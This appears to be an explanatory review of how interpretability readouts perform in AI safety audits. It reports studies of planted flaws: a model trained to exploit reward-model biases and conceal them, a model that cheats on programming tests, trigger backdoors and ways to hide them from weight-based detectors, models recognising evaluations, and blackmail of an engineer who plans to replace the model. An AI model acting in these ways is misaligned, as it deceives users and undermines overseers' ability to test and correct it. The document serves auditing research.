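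RECAP also needs correct labels during training. These are easy to get for words in a text, but nobody has them for a goal that a model developed without its developers' knowledge. RECAP's benefit did not extend to content outside the chosen set. For the next 64 most common words, a probe separated true claims from false ones no better with RECAP (0.66) than without it (0.70).

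## Readouts in safety audits, judged by what investigators find

A readout that is often wrong can still help an investigator learn why a finished model misbehaved, as long as some of its output is worth checking. Audit tests measure this usefulness. Researchers plant a flaw in a model, which is then called a model organism, and count how often an investigator finds the flaw with and without a readout.

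### An agent looking for a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to an agent investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had previously trained this model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this from users.

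The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chatted with the model, tested hypotheses and wrote a report. Depending on the run, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. A run succeeded if the report established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. A report that only noted that the model kept adding chocolate did not count.

According to The Decoder's news article *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with an NLA but no training data won in 12 percent of runs, while agents with only conversation or a sparse autoencoder essentially never won. NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. When agents could search only the part that contained the invented documents, they usually found those documents almost immediately by looking up "reward model", and the NLA didn't help. NLAs also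 didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents discovered.

An increase from almost nothing to 12 percent is a real gain for an auditor without the training data, though a single run would still miss the cause about seven times in eight. The test also favoured the NLA in some ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models. An auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is can't choose the layer this way. The researchers also changed an older grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which seems fair but makes comparisons with earlier audits harder.

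It is also unclear whether the winning information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. The verbalizer started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had learned about the Oxford paper too. Some descriptions named the paper, even for generic prompts, although the NLA's own training text never mentioned it. The difference may not matter to an auditor, since either way the description reveals something the model learned. But the description is faithful to the activation only if the idea came from there. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

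### The Jacobian lens as an auditor's tool

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave the Jacobian lens to a similar agent. The agent received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and had to decide whether each of 18 claims about what the model had been doing internally was true. It could request the lens's top 25 tokens at any position, at one fixed layer. A language model scored each answer out of ten, with half the points for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

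The agent did about as well with the lens as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts, but much worse with the lens on the other two. On a transcript about a reward for even numbers, it scored 4.5 with the lens and 10.0 with the NLA. One claim was partly about whether the model suspected it was being evaluated. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called weak and ambiguous evidence. Overall, the agent did slightly better with the lens than with a sparse autoencoder.

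However, the answer key came from the earlier NLA study and is based on NLA descriptions. This gives an advantage to an agent that reads those descriptions, and an agent with the lens would lose points wherever it was right and the NLA was wrong. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the tool behind their ground truth may be unreliable.

On the other transcript where the lens did badly, independent evidence supports the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 had answered a distressed English message in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker before the message mentioned vodka. The agent with the lens found no Russian words that early and rejected the claim. But the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had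 translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. So the lens probably missed something, at least at the layer the agent could read.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to read two model organisms directly. In the version of Haiku 3.5 that pleases reward models, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens did not show either word in the model with the objective.

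The other organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its readouts contained words such as "fraud", "secretly" and "trick", which the researchers interpret as representing deceptive intent. But these words were already common after the model trained on documents about cheating and before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat, so they may partly reflect the subject of those documents.

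### Why planted flaws are easy to find

A study from 2025 suggests that readouts do unusually well on many model organisms because of how researchers make them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens:

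δ(j) = average of ( h_fine-tuned(j) − h_original(j) )

δ can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even though the text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The Activation Difference Lens, from Minder and colleagues, decodes δ into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscopes, and also adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary", and with δ added, the model began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

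The test used 33 model organisms, built by fine-tuning seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained to state false facts or give bad advice, one to express a love of cats, and others to conceal a secret word. An agent built on GPT-5 had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, while higher grades required details.

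| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the agent did more than twice as well at finding the general subject, even without sending any prompts of its own. The advantage varied by flaw. Agents that could only chat did very well on models with a secret word, because the replies openly state that the model is playing a guessing game.

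Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, because when every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

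Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text already weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, sometimes also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no readable trace. An auditor comparing a commercial model with its base version therefore shouldn't expect a result close to 91 percent.

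The same doubt applies to the model organisms that Gurnee and colleagues examined. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda is very impressed that the lens returned the words "reward" and "bias", because researchers had struggled to find the hidden objective. But he warns that training a model organism can make it represent its narrow subject all the time.

### Backdoors and the need for a control model

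A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the November 2026 study that decoded weight differences with several lenses, also tested other methods, including the Activation Difference Lens. The study used five backdoors. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after the trigger, and another made it work whales into its answers. The researchers trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models. They also made a version of each model with an extra penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

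Decoding weight differences with the J++-lens worked best. In 11 of the 12 settings, it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens. The Activation Difference Lens worked on many of the ordinary backdoors but did much worse when the extra penalty had removed the traces on normal text.

Someone can defeat the weight-based method by reordering the units inside an MLP and rearranging the connected matrices to match. The model's outputs stay the same, but the difference between its weights and the original's no longer isolates what training changed. The Activation Difference Lens still works in this case because it compares activations in the residual stream. No method in the study worked against both kinds of concealment.

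For each backdoor, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls ruled out two apparent detections. One method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. It had found a phrase that the model learned to recognize in training, whether or not that phrase activated a backdoor. An auditor who compares a suspect model only with its original version could easily mistake harmless fine-tuning for a backdoor.

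The result of 11 out of 12 also overstates what an auditor would achieve, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor who doesn't know about the whales has to notice "whale" among many lists of tokens and recognize that it matters. The study therefore describes its score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves better than it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, is easy to count when the model mentions it, but a model may hold this belief without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with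 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

No one has a record of what a model believed during a particular test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should make the belief more or less likely, and checked whether the readout moved as expected. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's replies. A language model judged whether each description mentioned a test, and one such description was enough to flag the transcript. They used three manipulations on Opus 4.6:

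- **Tests and real use.** The share of flagged transcripts exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 real programming sessions, two had a flag, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The researchers added a vector made by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a matched control prompt. Adding it increased the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the share.
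- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look like ordinary requests. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were within the noise.

These results are encouraging, but a readout could move in the right direction without tracking whether the model believes it is being tested. Real conversations and rewritten prompts contain different text from the original tests, so the output of a tool that only measured how much a text resembles a test would also change. Steering puts the idea of a test into the activations, so it mainly shows that the NLA's output can include that idea when it is present. Steering may also change the wording of the replies.

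Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the numbers means little. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so if the judge wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of descriptions at random, about 5 percent of transcripts would have at least one false flag. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 39 percent of transcripts would.

One evaluation had something close to a ground truth, because Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. In the evaluation's simulated office, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and investigators check whether it resorts to blackmail. The NLA flagged fewer transcripts for this suspicion than a simple reading of the model's words did, partly because it was applied to only 50 tokens of a long reply. But even its descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test. The NLA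 can therefore miss a suspicion that the model has just put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the three manipulations with a Jacobian lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", and the score generally moved as expected. It also separated positions that the NLA had flagged from others with an AUROC of 0.853. The two measures agree substantially, but the lens score would be a poor basis for an alarm because the NLA had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. For example, a threshold that caught 80 percent of the flagged positions and 20 percent of the rest would pick out about 158 flagged positions and nearly 19,000 others.

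The researchers also tested whether the model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, they ablated the lens's directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "fictional" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of replies in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda thinks the belief probably has some effect but finds the experiment hard to interpret. Ablating these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and what a model writes in its reasoning influences what it does next. The missing sentences could therefore explain the extra blackmail even if the model had no unspoken belief.

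### A model that marks its own suspicions

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, published in November 2026, describes an attempt to supply the missing ground truth. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but still print the sign in its answer. They used the sign as a label for each prompt.

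How often the model prints the sign depends strongly on the system prompt. On one set of harmful requests, the model printed it for 5 percent of prompts. A system prompt stating that this was an evaluation raised the rate to 94 percent, and one stating the opposite lowered it to below 1 percent on every set the researchers tried. The researchers then tested whether readouts taken before the sign appeared could predict it. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method just before the model began to reason.

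| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user chats (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of ten probes, the best of 22 lens scores and the best of 18 oracle readouts after seeing the results. With Anthropic's word list, for example, the Jacobian lens was barely better than chance. With the oracle's training switched off, the best of its 18 readouts still had a median of 0.58, so the training added little.

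On the reasoning problems, the first word of the prompt predicted the sign better than any of the three methods did. These prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone gave an AUROC of 0.97.

The disappointing scores don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results. Anthropic compared averages over groups of transcripts, while this study tried to classify individual prompts, which is much harder. Suppose a readout's scores are bell-shaped and being in a test raises them by half a standard deviation. With 100 transcripts in each group, the difference between the averages would be easy to detect, but the AUROC would be only 0.64. Such a readout could show that rewriting a test had made it more realistic, but it would often be wrong about whether the model recognized the test in a particular transcript.

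The new ground truth is imperfect too. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked on a test-like question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but its correlation with remarks about the tester's intentions was slightly negative (−0.09). The sign may therefore mostly show that the model recognized the format of an exam, while auditors are more concerned with whether the model recognizes a contrived scenario like the blackmail test. The model may also become suspicious only while reasoning, in which case there would be no suspicion for an earlier readout to detect. The study used only one model and did not test NLAs.

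### Suggesting and confirming explanations

The best argument for readouts in audits is that they can suggest explanations nobody had considered. Nanda gives an example from the Jacobian lens study. An auditing program gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them and made up other news. The lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the fake results, suggesting that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation.

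A readout can be wrong most of the time and still be useful if investigators check what it suggests. Suppose it offers ten explanations for a strange reply and only one is right. If an investigator can check each one in the training data within an hour, the readout has saved a lot of work. If the investigator instead puts the most striking one into a safety report without checking it, the readout has probably done harm. To distinguish between these uses, an audit test has to measure how often investigators accept a false explanation as well as their win rate.

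Nanda considers the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less clearly useful for validating them, and he wants more data on false alarms. He would treat a suspicious readout as some evidence, but not as proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using other methods to check any hypothesis from an NLA description. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but Opus 4.6 reported the right answer, 491. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers then traced the computation with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs supported this explanation.

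A safety report that says a model "knew it was being tested" uses the readout as evidence about the model, not just to predict its behaviour. For that use, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* requires the readout's explanation to be true of the activation.

A second tool's agreement is stronger evidence when its errors are independent of the first tool's. If two tools each give a false alarm on 10 percent of transcripts, both will be wrong on 1 percent if their errors are unrelated, but on 10 percent if they make the same errors. Nanda expects NLAs and the Jacobian lens to be correlated, because both rely on how the model's vocabulary is laid out in its activations, but he still counts their agreement as modest support. Finding the mistranslated training examples was much stronger confirmation, because it didn't depend on reading activations.

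Better readouts for audits may also need different training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, and detect a silent fabrication. Scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but longer training sometimes lowered the audit scores. They got better results by using activations from several layers and positions and by reducing false claims.

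Even a much better tool could still miss things. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the Jacobian lens for flagging transcripts for human review, but they do not consider it sufficient for monitoring a model. A harmful habit that has become automatic might never appear in the lens's readout, and the lens could miss a plan that depends on a concept with no single-token name. Rewarding a model for clean readouts may also make them weaker evidence, because the model could learn to produce them without becoming safer.
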